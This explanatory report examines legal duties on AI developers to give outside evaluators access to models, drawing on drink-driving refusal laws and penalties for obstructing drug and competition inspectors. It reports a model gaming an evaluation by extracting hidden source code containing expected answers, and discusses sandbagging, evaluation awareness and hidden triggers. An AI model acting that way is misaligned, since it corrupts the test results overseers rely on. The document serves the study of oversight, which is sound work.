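# Legal duties on AI developers to let evaluators test their models, and penalties for refusal or obstruction

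## What evaluators need from developers, and how access can be denied

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, especially whether it could help someone cause serious harm, such as by launching a cyberattack or making a weapon. Developers run these tests on their own models. Government institutes, nonprofits and private auditors also run them, and these outside testers are called evaluators.

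Before release, the developer of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) normally holds the only copy, so evaluators must ask the developer for access. In most places, the law allows the developer to refuse. The law could impose an access duty, an obligation to let evaluators test the model or inspect material about it. It could also punish developers who refuse or who spoil the test, even if nobody can show that the model would have caused harm.

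Outside testing currently depends mostly on the developer's consent. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is among the best-known evaluators. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluations since March 2023 and marks 12 of them as partnerships with the developer. The other three cover models from the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen families, which METR could test without the developers because they had already been released.

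### One evaluation, from agreement to report

To test a model, evaluators give it questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). If the model turns out to be good at hacking, the developer might make it decline hacking requests from the general public, or delay the release.

In June, METR (2026) reported on its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, which it carried out under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI provided the final model and a "railfree" version, both through an API (a connection that lets outsiders send inputs and receive outputs while the model stays on the developer's servers). It also provided the model's unedited reasoning, a setup guide, and written answers to a questionnaire about risk.

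METR then tested the model on a suite of software tasks to estimate its "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human needs. The model cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (95% confidence interval 13 to 11,400) when it excluded the cheating attempts.

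METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI, the company whose model it was testing, had shared.

OpenAI's communications and legal team then had to review and approve METR's report. METR understood the review to be a check for confidential material and says it changed no conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to mistake the exercise for robust formal oversight. Similarly, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) drafted a summary that Anthropic could review and edit, and the agreed text went into the system card, the document a developer publishes alongside a new model.

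### What access consists of

An evaluator first needs the right version of the model. The version customers use has safeguards, so testing it may measure the safeguards rather than the capability behind them. OpenAI (2026) says this is why some outside cyber evaluations use versions with lowered safeguards. A "helpful-only" version, without the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, serves the same purpose. The version tested also has to be close to the one that will be released. OpenAI said in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, that it had given outside assessors both early checkpoints (snapshots saved during training) and the final launch candidates of its model o3.

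Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An evaluator who can read it is better able to distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that is refusing or holding back. The chain of thought may also reveal evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, which may change how the model behaves.

Access also varies in how much of the model's internals an evaluator can see. With black-box access, an evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs, sometimes including the model's reasoning. White-box access includes the weights, which are the learned numbers that make the model work, and the activations, which are the internal states it passes through while producing an answer. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that black-box tests are losing their value as models become more aware that they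 are being tested. Apollo, which specialises in detecting deception by AI models, wants evaluators to have at least raw reasoning, activations, versions with reduced safeguards and the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further). It also proposes that outside testers get access equivalent to what the developer's own testers relied on, unless the developer can show that outside testers do not need it.

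Documents and staff can give evaluators information that the model's outputs don't. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it saw five passages missing from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and it got answers to more than two dozen questions. Incident investigations require more access. The Decoder reports that, according to METR, investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff, and a full investigation could take weeks or months. Interviews are only useful if employees feel free to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees over their handling of sensitive information. Two of them believe they were actually dismissed because of how they communicated with evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

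Running thousands of trials takes computing power and time, and a cap on queries can leave an evaluator with too few results to draw statistically meaningful conclusions. METR had API access to Claude Opus 5.5 for 10 business days and used it for five tasks.

An evaluator also needs permission to report its findings. This permission became the main point of dispute in autumn 2026. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes a contract, seen by the news agency, that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Anthropic has since loosened its terms for some evaluators. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the company gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same system access as its own risk teams, but not access to customer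 data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Under that deal, Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question.

A developer can give evaluators deep access and still limit what they publish. In a separate project, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared sensitive internal data and then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions make the work harder for others to check, but defended them, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go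 faster.

### Three levels of access

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort these components into three levels, partly to spell out what counts as the "appropriate" access that the EU's code of practice for AI developers calls for. Their middle level depends on "grey-box" access, a limited view of the model's internals. It might include the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, or the ability to fine-tune the model on the evaluator's own data.

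| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | What the evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including helpful-only versions, checkpoints and reasoning | Minimal: system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), topics in the training data, assertions about internal test results | At least 20 business days | Basic assurance; the test will probably catch only obvious vulnerabilities |
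| AL2 | Grey-box: fine-tuning, probabilities, responses of the safety filters | Substantial: adds how the developer ran its own tests, and the settings in which the model runs | At least 20 business days | More reliable capability estimates, and a targeted test of the safeguards |
| AL3 | White-box: activations, gradients (the signals that steer training), custom fine-tuning | Comprehensive: adds full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Probably the most accurate estimate of the upper limit of capability, and a check on the developer's own claims |

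Each level is a package of components, and a developer can mix levels, but more of one component does not make up for the lack of another. For example, a hidden trigger planted in a model is very hard to find from outside, even for an evaluator who has the entire training dataset. Charnock and colleagues relied on public information, so they may have misjudged what access developers grant in private. Their scheme is a non-binding proposal.

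Measured against it, current practice is uneven. The 10 business days for Claude Opus 5.5 were less than even the lowest level calls for. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no case in which outsiders had been given white-box access to a closed model. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors ten months later, and that one of them, Goodfire, will analyse model internals.

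Limited access weakens negative findings more than positive ones. If an evaluator with black-box access gets a model to write a working attack on a power grid, the model has that capability, and deeper access would hardly change the finding. If the evaluator fails, the model may lack the capability, or the evaluator may have lacked the time or the right version of the model. A developer that wants an evaluation to find no dangerous capabilities therefore has an incentive to limit access.

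### Four ways to defeat a test

Suppose a government institute asks an invented developer, Larkfield, to let it test whether a new model can plan attacks on power grids. Larkfield could defeat the test in at least four ways.

- **Open refusal.** Larkfield writes back that it will not take part.
- **Delay.** Larkfield agrees in March, spends seven weeks negotiating a confidentiality agreement, and sends the login details on the Friday before a Monday launch.
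- **Restriction.** The institute gets access on time, but only to the customer version, with the reasoning hidden and a cap of 200 queries a day. The model declines nearly all of them.
- **Deception.** Larkfield delivers an older and weaker checkpoint under the new model's name.

Obstruction is conduct short of open refusal that defeats a test, and it includes delay, restriction and deception. It is harder to deal with than open refusal, because delay and restriction in particular look a lot like ordinary caution. Developers do have reason to be cautious, since an evaluator who can see the model's output probabilities may be able to work out its size and architecture, and a leaked list of ways around the safety filters would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues take both risks seriously, but think secure interfaces, confidentiality agreements and on-site testing can mostly contain them.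 Without a deadline and a list of what the developer must hand over, an outsider will struggle to tell whether seven weeks of negotiation is stalling or a small legal team doing its job.

Deception is the clearest wrong of the four and probably the hardest to detect. Sandbagging, which means deliberate underperformance on a test, complicates matters further. A developer can train a model to sandbag, but a model may also do it without being instructed to, in which case the institute gets a false result even though the developer has hidden nothing.

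### State testers and hired auditors

Who asks for access matters legally. A state body tests for public purposes and chooses its own questions, but it may have no power to compel access. The US AI Safety Institute, part of the Department of Commerce, obtained access to new OpenAI and Anthropic models in August 2024 through signed agreements, as SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute* reports.

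An auditor hired by a developer gets its access through a contract. The developer picks the auditor, pays it and negotiates the scope. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, one that works inside the developer. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will fund that work directly, and the two firms already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

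METR takes no payment for its assessments, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But it uses access and computing credit that developers provide, and a developer unhappy with one report can decline to provide them for the next.

A developer that refuses to let a state body use its statutory power to test has disobeyed a legal demand, whereas one that refuses an auditor may simply hire another. If a statute relies on hired auditors, its penalties therefore have to apply to something other than the refusal itself, such as failing to obtain any audit, withholding information from the auditor, or misleading it.

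### What the law can punish

Suppose Larkfield releases its model untested and a criminal gang uses it to black out a region. The law could punish Larkfield for the harm, but only after the damage was done. A prosecutor would have to prove the blackout, the model's part in it and, in most systems, some fault by Larkfield.

The law could also set a safety rule, such as a ban on releasing a model with this capability unless it has certain safeguards, and punish violations whether or not an attack follows. But someone would still have to prove that the model had the capability, and the best evidence would have come from the test that Larkfield prevented.

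The law could instead punish Larkfield for hindering the inquiry. Lawyers call this a procedural penalty, and it is separate from any sanction for the wrong under inquiry. One type, the refusal offence, punishes failure to submit to a test, whatever the test would have shown. The prosecutor has to prove that the institute had the power to demand the test, that it made the demand properly, and that Larkfield did not comply.

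Hindering an inquiry can be punished without proof of harm, because the wrong is the loss of evidence, which happens as soon as the developer refuses. If the law also required proof of danger, developers would gain most from refusing when the test results would have been worst. Drink-driving law handles the same problem by punishing a driver who refuses a breath test, whether or not the driver was drunk.

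Such an offence will sometimes punish a developer whose model was harmless and that refused access to protect its trade secrets. But nobody can tell harmless models from dangerous ones before testing them, so an access duty that excused the harmless would excuse everyone. This argument seems right only if the test could have told them apart. If the institute had asked only for two days with the customer version, a clean result would have meant very little, so the case for punishing Larkfield's refusal would be weak.

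## Offences of refusing a breath or blood test

The first drink-driving laws set no numerical limit. Prosecutors normally needed witnesses who had seen the driver sway or heard slurred speech under laws like New Jersey's of 1906, perhaps the earliest in the United States. In 1939 Indiana became the first state to presume intoxication from a blood alcohol level, and others followed. Prosecutors then needed a measurement, and a breath machine works only if the driver blows into it for several seconds. The U.S. Supreme Court (2016) told this history in *Birchfield v. North Dakota* to explain why states began to penalise drivers who refuse a test.

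Britain and Canada penalise refusal too. Courts in all three countries have had decades to decide when a demand for a test is valid, which excuses count, and what happens when police cannot carry out the test they demanded.

### Britain's two tests

British police normally test a driver in two stages, and refusal is a separate offence at each. The first is a quick "preliminary" test, usually at the roadside, which only indicates whether the driver is likely to be over the limit. The specimens taken at the second stage determine whether the driver is actually over it, as New Law Journal's *Road Traffic* (2007) notes in its report of *Breckon v DPP*.

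Section 6 of the Road Traffic Act 1988, in *Part I Principal Road Safety Provisions*, lets a constable demand a preliminary test on any of four grounds:

- The constable reasonably suspects that the person is driving, trying to drive or in charge of a vehicle on a road or in a public place, with alcohol or a drug in the body.
- The constable reasonably suspects that the person was doing so earlier and still has alcohol or a drug in the body.
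- The constable reasonably suspects that the person committed a traffic offence while the vehicle was moving.
- There has been an accident, and the constable reasonably believes that the person was driving or in charge of a vehicle involved.

The last two grounds do not require any sign of drinking. Except after an accident, the constable who gives the test must be in uniform. A driver who fails to co-operate "without reasonable excuse" commits an offence.

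A constable who reasonably suspects alcohol or drugs can arrest a driver for failing to co-operate with a roadside test, according to the law firm Olliers' guide *What Happens If You Refuse a Roadside Breath or Drug Test?* The second test then usually follows at the police station.

That test falls under section 7 of the *Road Traffic Act 1988*. A constable investigating a drink-driving offence may require two specimens of breath for analysis on a government-approved type of device, or a specimen of blood or urine for a laboratory test. At a police station, the constable needs a specific reason to ask for blood or urine, such as a medical condition that prevents a breath test or the lack of a reliable device. If a doctor thinks that taking blood would be medically wrong, the constable can't require it but may ask for urine. Unlike section 6, section 7 also requires the constable to warn the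 driver that failing to provide a specimen may lead to prosecution.

A driver can commit the section 7 offence without openly refusing, for example by blowing too weakly. In an appeal by a driver named Longstaff, the High Court read the offence together with section 11(3) of the Act, under which a breath specimen counts only if it is large enough to analyse and the driver gives it in a way that lets the analysis work.

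The penalties are much heavier for refusing the second test than for refusing the preliminary one. Under Schedule 2 to the Road Traffic Offenders Act 1988, as it stood in 2025, a court in England or Wales could fine a driver up to £1,000 for refusing the preliminary test. It would normally add four penalty points to the driver's licence, and it could choose to impose a ban. A driver who refused the second test faced up to six months in prison, an unlimited fine and, in ordinary cases, a ban of at least 12 months. Driving over the limit carried the same penalties.

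The low penalty for refusing at the first stage probably does little harm, because the driver can still face arrest and a second demand. A low penalty at the second stage would do more harm, because a refusal there could leave the police with no measurement to use in court.

### What counts as a reasonable excuse

The Act does not define "reasonable excuse". The Court of Appeal held in *R v Lennard* (1973) that an excuse is reasonable only if the driver is physically or mentally unable to provide the specimen, or if providing it would seriously endanger the driver's health. The judges gave the example of a man with a permanent tracheotomy, who breathes through an opening in his throat. Wanting to speak to a solicitor first was not a reasonable excuse. In a later case, a driver had a reasonable excuse because his English was too poor for him to understand the demand.

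The High Court's *Director of Public Prosecutions v Camp* (2017) reviews these cases and confirms that once a driver raises an excuse, the prosecution has to disprove it. Michael Camp was driving erratically in Spalding, Lincolnshire, when an officer stopped him. He had wet himself and needed help to get out of the car. His roadside reading was 120 microgrammes of alcohol per 100 millilitres of breath, more than three times the English limit of 35. At the station he tried several times to blow into the machine, but never for long enough. The officer testified that Camp was too drunk to do it.

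The district judge acquitted him, reasoning that inability to blow was a reasonable excuse. The High Court disagreed, holding that inability might explain a failure to blow without being a reasonable excuse, and that it was not one on these facts. Otherwise a driver too drunk to blow would have a defence that a less drunk driver lacked, which Parliament was unlikely to have intended. The court left open what would happen if the driver were unconscious.

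Camp's lawyer also argued that the police should have moved on to a blood test. The court held that the police had the power to do so but no duty. Failing to provide a specimen is an offence in its own right, and the prosecution does not have to show that the police tried every other way of getting the evidence.

### Implied consent in the United States

American states began by making the test a condition of driving. In 1953 New York passed the first "implied consent" law, under which anyone who drives on the state's roads agrees in advance to be tested if the police suspect them of drink-driving. All 50 states now have such laws. Drivers who refuse usually lose their licence for a time, and prosecutors can use the refusal as evidence that they were drunk.

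The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the use of a refusal as evidence in *South Dakota v. Neville* (1983). Police stopped Neville after he drove through a stop sign, and he staggered as he got out of the car. He refused a blood test and told the officers that he was too drunk to pass. They had warned him that he could lose his licence, but not that his refusal could be used against him in court. The state courts had excluded the evidence, reasoning that the state had compelled him to incriminate himself, which the Fifth Amendment forbids.

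The Supreme Court reversed that decision. It had held in 1966 that a state may force a suspect to give blood, because blood is physical evidence and not testimony. The Court reasoned that if the state could compel the test, it was no worse to let the suspect choose between taking it and refusing with consequences. The state wanted Neville to take the test, and a failed test would have been stronger evidence than his refusal. The Court described the right to refuse as "a matter of grace" from the legislature, unlike the constitutional right to silence. It also called a one-year loss of licence for refusing "unquestionably legitimate", provided the driver gets a fair procedure.

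*Neville* left open the harder question of whether a state may make refusal a crime, because South Dakota had not done so. Minnesota had by the early 1990s, and North Dakota followed in 2013. In *Birchfield*, the Supreme Court considered three cases from those two states together, this time under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches.

Danny Birchfield drove off a North Dakota highway. A roadside test put his blood alcohol at 0.254%, more than three times the legal limit, and he then refused a blood test. Minnesota police arrested William Bernard after a truck got stuck in a river, and he refused a breath test. Steve Beylund agreed to a blood test after an officer told him that refusing was a crime.

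The Court treated both tests as searches but allowed only the breath test without a warrant. Police may search a person they have lawfully arrested, so the Court weighed how far each test intrudes on privacy against how much the state needs it. A breath test involves blowing into a tube, produces a single number and leaves no sample behind. A blood test pierces the skin, and the police can keep the sample and extract other information from it. The state had a strong need for a reading, but a breath test usually met it, and police could seek a warrant for a blood test when it did not.

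The Court therefore reversed Birchfield's conviction and allowed Bernard's prosecution to stand. It sent Beylund's case back for the state court to reconsider whether he had consented voluntarily, given that the officer's warning was partly wrong. According to publicdefenders.us, the Court compared refusing a lawful test with obstructing a valid search warrant. SCOTUSblog's *States prevail on breath (but not blood) tests without a warrant* reports that Justice Sonia Sotomayor would have required a warrant for breath tests too.

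| What the state may do to a driver who refuses | Breath test after a lawful arrest | Blood test without a warrant |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend the licence | Yes | Yes |
| Use the refusal as evidence at trial | Yes | Yes |
| Prosecute the refusal as a crime | Yes | No, unless an emergency or another exception applies |

North Dakota also argued that drivers consent to blood tests by using its roads. The Court accepted that idea for civil penalties but not for criminal ones, because there must be a limit to what a person agrees to by driving.

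### What a person accepts by driving

The European Court of Human Rights relied on a similar idea in *O'Halloran and Francis v. the United Kingdom* (2007). That case concerned the duty of a vehicle's keeper to tell the police who was driving at the time of a suspected offence. The duty raised the same basic objection as breath tests, that the state was forcing people to help convict themselves.

Speed cameras had caught both men's cars. O'Halloran admitted that he had been driving. Francis refused to say who had been driving his, and magistrates fined him £750, ordered him to pay £250 in costs and gave him three penalty points, according to *Practice and Procedure* from the LCCSA, a London association of criminal solicitors. The maximum fine was £1,000.

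Fifteen of the 17 judges found no violation. According to a summary on the legal database BAILII, the Court accepted that the United Kingdom had applied direct compulsion. But it held that people who choose to own or drive cars know the activity is regulated, because cars can cause grave injury, and can be taken to have accepted certain duties, including the duty to name the driver.

Both dissenting judges of the European Court of Human Rights criticised this reasoning. Judge Stanislav Pavlovschi thought it contrary to the letter and spirit of the European Convention on Human Rights. Judge Egbert Myjer wrote that the majority was relying on implied consent without using the term, and that being effective does not make a wrong method right.

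The dissenters have a point about the word "choose", since many people need a car to get to work and few of them think about police powers when they buy one. The main justification for the duty seems to be the danger of the activity, with consent added to make the duty look voluntary. But danger alone would justify almost any duty, so the argument needs a limit like the one in *Birchfield*, which depends on how intrusive the particular demand is and whether a milder one would be enough.

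### When the police cannot carry out the test

Canada's Criminal Code also punishes anyone who refuses a breath demand without reasonable excuse. In *R. v. Breault* (2023), the Supreme Court of Canada considered whether police can make such a demand when they have no device with them.

In April 2017, trail patrollers in Quebec told two officers that a drunk man was driving an all-terrain vehicle. The officers found Pascal Breault, whose breath smelled strongly of alcohol. At 1:41 p.m. one of them radioed for a screening device, which a colleague about 10 minutes away agreed to bring. He then demanded that Breault provide a breath sample "forthwith", without mentioning that they did not yet have a device. Breault refused three times, starting at 1:45, saying he had not been driving. By about 2:00 the device had not arrived, and the officers cancelled their request for it.

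A municipal court convicted him, but all eight Supreme Court judges who decided the final appeal agreed that he should be acquitted. They held that "forthwith" means immediately, which allows time to prepare a device and explain it to the driver, but not to have one delivered.

The judges gave two main reasons. First, Canadian police do not have to let a driver call a lawyer before the roadside test, and this limit on a constitutional right is justified only because the stop is so short, so a long wait removes the justification. Second, drivers must be able to tell on the spot, without a lawyer, whether refusing is a crime. If the validity of the demand depended on how quickly a device arrived, a driver who refused at once might be guilty, while one who agreed and then refused after a long wait might not be.

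The prosecution argued that this interpretation would weaken the deterrent, since police do not always carry a device. The judges replied that fighting drink-driving, though important, did not entitle them to distort the statute. They allowed exceptions for unusual circumstances, which the prosecution has to prove. For example, an officer may wait 15 minutes if alcohol left in the driver's mouth would make the result inaccurate. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* explains that tight budgets and a shortage of devices do not count as unusual circumstances.

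Breault didn't know the device was missing and refused for an unrelated reason. He still won, because the demand was invalid regardless of why he refused.

When no reliable breath-testing device is available, British law usually lets the police change their demand. If there is none at the roadside, they can ask for breath at the station, and if there is none at the station, they can ask for blood or urine. vLex's *Specimens for laboratory testing* describes a case from Northern Ireland, *Russell v Devine* (2003), in which the police required blood because no officer trained to use the breath machine was available.

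These cases support a general rule that the state can punish a refusal only if the tester was able to carry out the test it demanded. The rule does not protect someone like Camp, who had drunk too much to use a working machine.

In 2018, Canada replaced the provision with a nearly identical one and gave police a new power to test drivers without any suspicion, but only if the officer is already carrying a testing device.

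### How large the refusal penalty has to be

Suppose a driver expects a penalty F for failing the test, and thinks that this will happen with probability p. Taking the test then costs the driver pF on average. Refusing brings a certain penalty R. A driver who cares only about penalties will refuse whenever

R < pF

Suppose a driver who fails the test is banned from driving for 24 months (F = 24), and one who refuses it is banned for 12 months (R = 12).

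| Driver | Chance of failing (p) | Expected ban from taking the test (pF) | Choice if R = 12 | Choice if R = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | 0.01 | 0.24 months | Takes the test | Takes the test |
| Unsure after two glasses of wine | 0.40 | 9.6 months | Takes the test | Takes the test |
| Obviously drunk | 0.95 | 22.8 months | Refuses | Takes the test |

With the 12-month penalty for refusing, the police get readings from the sober driver and the unsure one but not from the drunk one. Anyone who thinks they are more likely than not to fail does better by refusing. If the penalty for refusing is at least as high as the penalty for failing, no driver gains by refusing, however likely they are to fail.

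This is harder when F varies from driver to driver. In North Dakota at the time of *Birchfield*, a first offender normally faced a fine and a licence suspension, but one with a blood alcohol level of 0.16% or more had to spend at least two days in jail, and repeat offenders faced heavier penalties. A refusal penalty that matched the ordinary offence would have been too low for the most dangerous drivers, which is why, according to the U.S. Supreme Court, some states made refusal a crime. Canada deals with the problem by setting its minimum fine for a first refusal at C$2,000, the same as for a driver at twice the legal limit and double the minimum for a driver just over it.

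A driver who refuses may also be convicted of drink-driving anyway, on the officer's evidence and the refusal itself. Call the probability of that q. If the two penalties add up, refusing costs R + qF, and the driver refuses only when

R < (p − q)F

For the obviously drunk driver, with q = 0.5, the right-hand side falls from 22.8 months to 10.8, so the 12-month penalty is now enough. The evidence rule in *Neville* therefore partly substitutes for a higher penalty, but it cannot fully replace one if, as the Court thought, juries find a failed test more convincing than a refusal.

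Real drivers are less calculating than this, especially when drunk. Birchfield refused after a trooper told him that refusing was a crime, and his sentence included 30 days in jail, 20 of them suspended. A high refusal penalty also falls on people who refuse out of principle, panic or distrust of the machine, which the formula leaves out. When R equals F, a sober person who refuses for one of these reasons gets the same punishment as a drunk one.

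### Do tougher penalties reduce refusals?

The *Birchfield* opinion cites two sets of figures. The first comes from a National Highway Traffic Safety Administration report comparing states' refusal rates in 2011. On average, more than a fifth of drivers asked to take a test refused. The rate was 21% in North Dakota, which had not yet made refusal a crime, and 12% in Minnesota, which had.

The second is an earlier figure for Minnesota, from a 1995 article by Ross and colleagues in *Alcohol, Drugs and Driving*. In 1988, the year before the state's first criminal refusal law took effect, 24% of drivers refused. By 2011 the rate had halved, which means about 120 more tests for every 1,000 drivers asked.

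Both comparisons are consistent with the formula, but neither comes close to proving that the criminal penalty caused the difference. The first compares places that may also differ in licence suspensions, police practice and which drivers officers ask to take a test. The second follows a single state over 23 years with no comparison group, so other changes in Minnesota during that time could have affected the result. The Court claimed only that the law "may partly explain" Minnesota's low rate.

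A better design would track refusal rates in North Dakota before and after its 2013 law and compare them with rates in similar states that did not change their laws. It would also need to show which drivers had stopped refusing, because a law that persuaded only borderline drivers to take the test would lower the refusal rate without changing the behaviour of the people it was aimed at.

Road deaths are even weaker evidence. The Court noted that alcohol-related deaths fell from about 25,000 a year in the early 1980s to under 10,000 in 2014. But states also lowered the legal limit and toughened drink-driving penalties generally over that period, so these totals don't show how much the refusal laws contributed.

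### Inability, faulty machines and secret software

The most obvious objection to a refusal offence is that some people cannot blow hard enough. British law addresses this with a defence of reasonable excuse and by allowing blood or urine tests instead of breath tests. Both protections are limited. The police may offer a blood test but do not have to, as the court found in *Camp*. Courts often expect medical evidence of the inability, and judges have warned magistrates not to be gullible. Doing one's best is not enough by itself. Still, the defence can succeed without medical evidence. In *DPP v Pearman*, a 1992 case discussed in *Camp*, a driver persuaded the magistrates by her own testimony that shock had contributed to her inability to give a specimen.

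Another problem is that the law compels drivers to use machines that may be faulty. Under section 7 of the British Act, a constable who has reason to think that a breath machine has given an unreliable result can ask for another specimen, but the driver's doubts do not trigger this safeguard. Approval of a type of machine is also weak evidence that the one in a particular police station works. South Dakota's rules at the time of *Neville* gave drivers more control, because a driver who took the police test could have a second one, at his own expense, from a person of his choosing.

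Checking the machine itself is often harder. Bruce Schneier and Jon Penney, in *AI and Microdirectives* (2023), write that American courts have found serious flaws in breath-test devices and their software. Defendants still struggle to see the source code because manufacturers and courts often refuse access, and the few who have won it usually fought for years. The essay names no cases, so it gives little idea of how common these disputes are. By contrast, the *Birchfield* opinion describes the machines as generally regarded as very reliable, since federal standards require accurate results at both low and high alcohol levels.

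The testing machine's software is irrelevant to a charge of refusal, because there is no reading to dispute. It matters to a driver who took the test only because refusing was a crime, and who now faces a conviction based on a reading that the defence cannot check. It is better to require drivers to take the test and let them challenge the result afterwards, with access to the machine's records and code. If the courts deny that access, drivers have lost the right to refuse without gaining a fair chance to challenge the result.

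## Penalties for companies that obstruct drug inspectors, competition authorities and online safety regulators

A law against corporate obstruction has to cover a much wider range of conduct than a drink-driving law. A driver can do little to defeat a breath test except refuse it or fail to blow properly, but a company can arrange for staff to be away during an inspection, redact records and have its lawyers ask for more time. The penalty also has to be severe enough to matter to a company.

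The United States, the European Union and Britain all penalize companies that obstruct regulators. US law bars a drug maker from selling medicine made in a factory that blocks inspectors. The EU fines companies a share of their turnover for obstructing competition investigations. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, can fine websites that ignore its questions. The American forum 4chan has ignored them since April 2025. None of these authorities has to show that its inquiry would have found anything wrong.

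### US drug inspections

US law bans the sale of "adulterated" drugs. The term normally refers to the condition of the drug or the factory that made it. A summary of the statute by PolicyRisk, a website that republishes federal law, mentions filthy or contaminated ingredients and dirty factories. In 2012 Congress added a rule, now 21 U.S.C. 351(j), under which a drug also counts as adulterated, whatever it contains, if the factory's owner, operator or agent "delays, denies, or limits an inspection, or refuses to permit entry or inspection". Congress extended the rule to medical devices in 2017.

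Congress also told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which inspects the factories, to explain what counts as delaying, denying, limiting or refusing an inspection. FDA's current guidance, *Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing a Drug or Device Inspection* (2024), explains this mostly through examples.

| Verb | Conduct that may break the rule | Explanation that FDA might accept |
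|---|---|---|
| Delay | Asking for a later start date without giving a reason; leaving the investigator in a conference room without the necessary documents | The factory makes the drug once a month and wants the visit to coincide with production |
| Deny | Sending staff home and telling the investigator that the factory is not producing anything | An unannounced investigator arrives during scheduled maintenance |
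| Limit | Stopping a production line so that the investigator cannot watch it; deleting columns from a spreadsheet before handing it over | The investigator lacks the safety training needed to enter that area |
| Refuse | Leaving a door locked; not answering the investigator's calls when staff are clearly at work | No specific example, but FDA will consider any reasonable explanation |

The verbs overlap, and together they cover all four ways the invented developer Larkfield could defeat a test. FDA treats deception as a form of denial. Capping the evaluator's queries and hiding the model's reasoning would be similar to giving an inspector a spreadsheet with columns missing. Doing nothing can also count as refusal, as when a factory doesn't answer FDA's calls.

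The rule protects only inspections that FDA has the power to carry out. For example, a factory may redact records, but not to hide information that FDA is entitled to see. The statute excludes financial data, prices, most personnel files and some research data from inspection, so a factory can redact those without penalty. Without this boundary, refusing any request from an inspector could count as "limiting" an inspection.

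FDA is vaguer about time limits. It expects records within a "reasonable" time and gives no number of days, although it accepts that a large or off-site archive takes longer to search. The guidance is not binding on FDA or anyone else, so a company can dispute its examples in court.

#### The warning letter to Wockhardt

FDA used the new rule in a July 2013 warning letter to Wockhardt, an Indian drug maker. That March, FDA investigators visiting the company's plant at Waluj in western India saw torn records in a waste area and asked a quality assurance officer to bring them. The officer brought about 20 papers, but none were the ones the investigators had seen. When an investigator asked about unlabelled vials in the laboratory, an employee started pouring the contents down the drain.

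This case is harder than one in which a company refuses entry. Wockhardt let the investigators in, and they found serious manufacturing problems. The torn papers and the vials might have contained evidence of more, but FDA did not have to prove that they did.

FDA had already barred most of the plant's products from the United States in May 2013, and Wockhardt estimated that it could lose about $100 million in annual sales. The manufacturing problems alone would have justified a ban, so that loss should not be counted as a penalty for obstruction.

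#### How the penalty reaches the product

Section 351(j) contains no fine, and the consequences come from other sections on adulterated drugs. One of them, in FDA's copy of the statute, bans people from receiving such a drug in interstate commerce and passing it on, so it affects the factory's distributors too. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, reports that another provision of the 2012 Act lets FDA inspectors detain drugs they believe to be adulterated. Refusing entry or inspection is itself a prohibited act, according to the official text on govinfo, and can lead to prosecution.

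Foreign factories are the most interesting case for AI, since the developer of a model will often be outside the country that wants to test it. FDA can't force its way into a plant in India, but the law lets it stop the plant's drugs at the American border if they merely appear to be adulterated. It can do this without an Indian court's approval and without having to collect a fine.

### A broken seal and some deleted messages

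The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, can inspect a company's offices unannounced and copy its files. Article 23(1) of Regulation 1/2003 lets the Commission fine a company up to 1% of its total turnover for the previous business year if the company hinders the inquiry "intentionally or negligently". The grounds include refusing an inspection ordered by formal decision, producing incomplete records, giving misleading answers and breaking a seal. The regulation that this one replaced in 2004 capped such fines at €5,000.

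In May 2006 inspectors searched the Munich offices of E.ON Energie, a German power company. They could not finish in a day, so they locked the documents they had collected in a room and sealed the door with a plastic film that displays the word "VOID" if someone peels it off. The word was visible when they returned the next morning.

E.ON said that nobody had opened the door. It suggested that vibrations had disturbed the film, that a cleaner had wiped it with a strong product, or that the film was past its shelf life. The Commission rejected these explanations after taking expert evidence, and in January 2008 it fined the company €38 million, about 0.14% of its turnover. The inspectors had not yet listed the documents in the room, so the Commission could not say whether any were missing.

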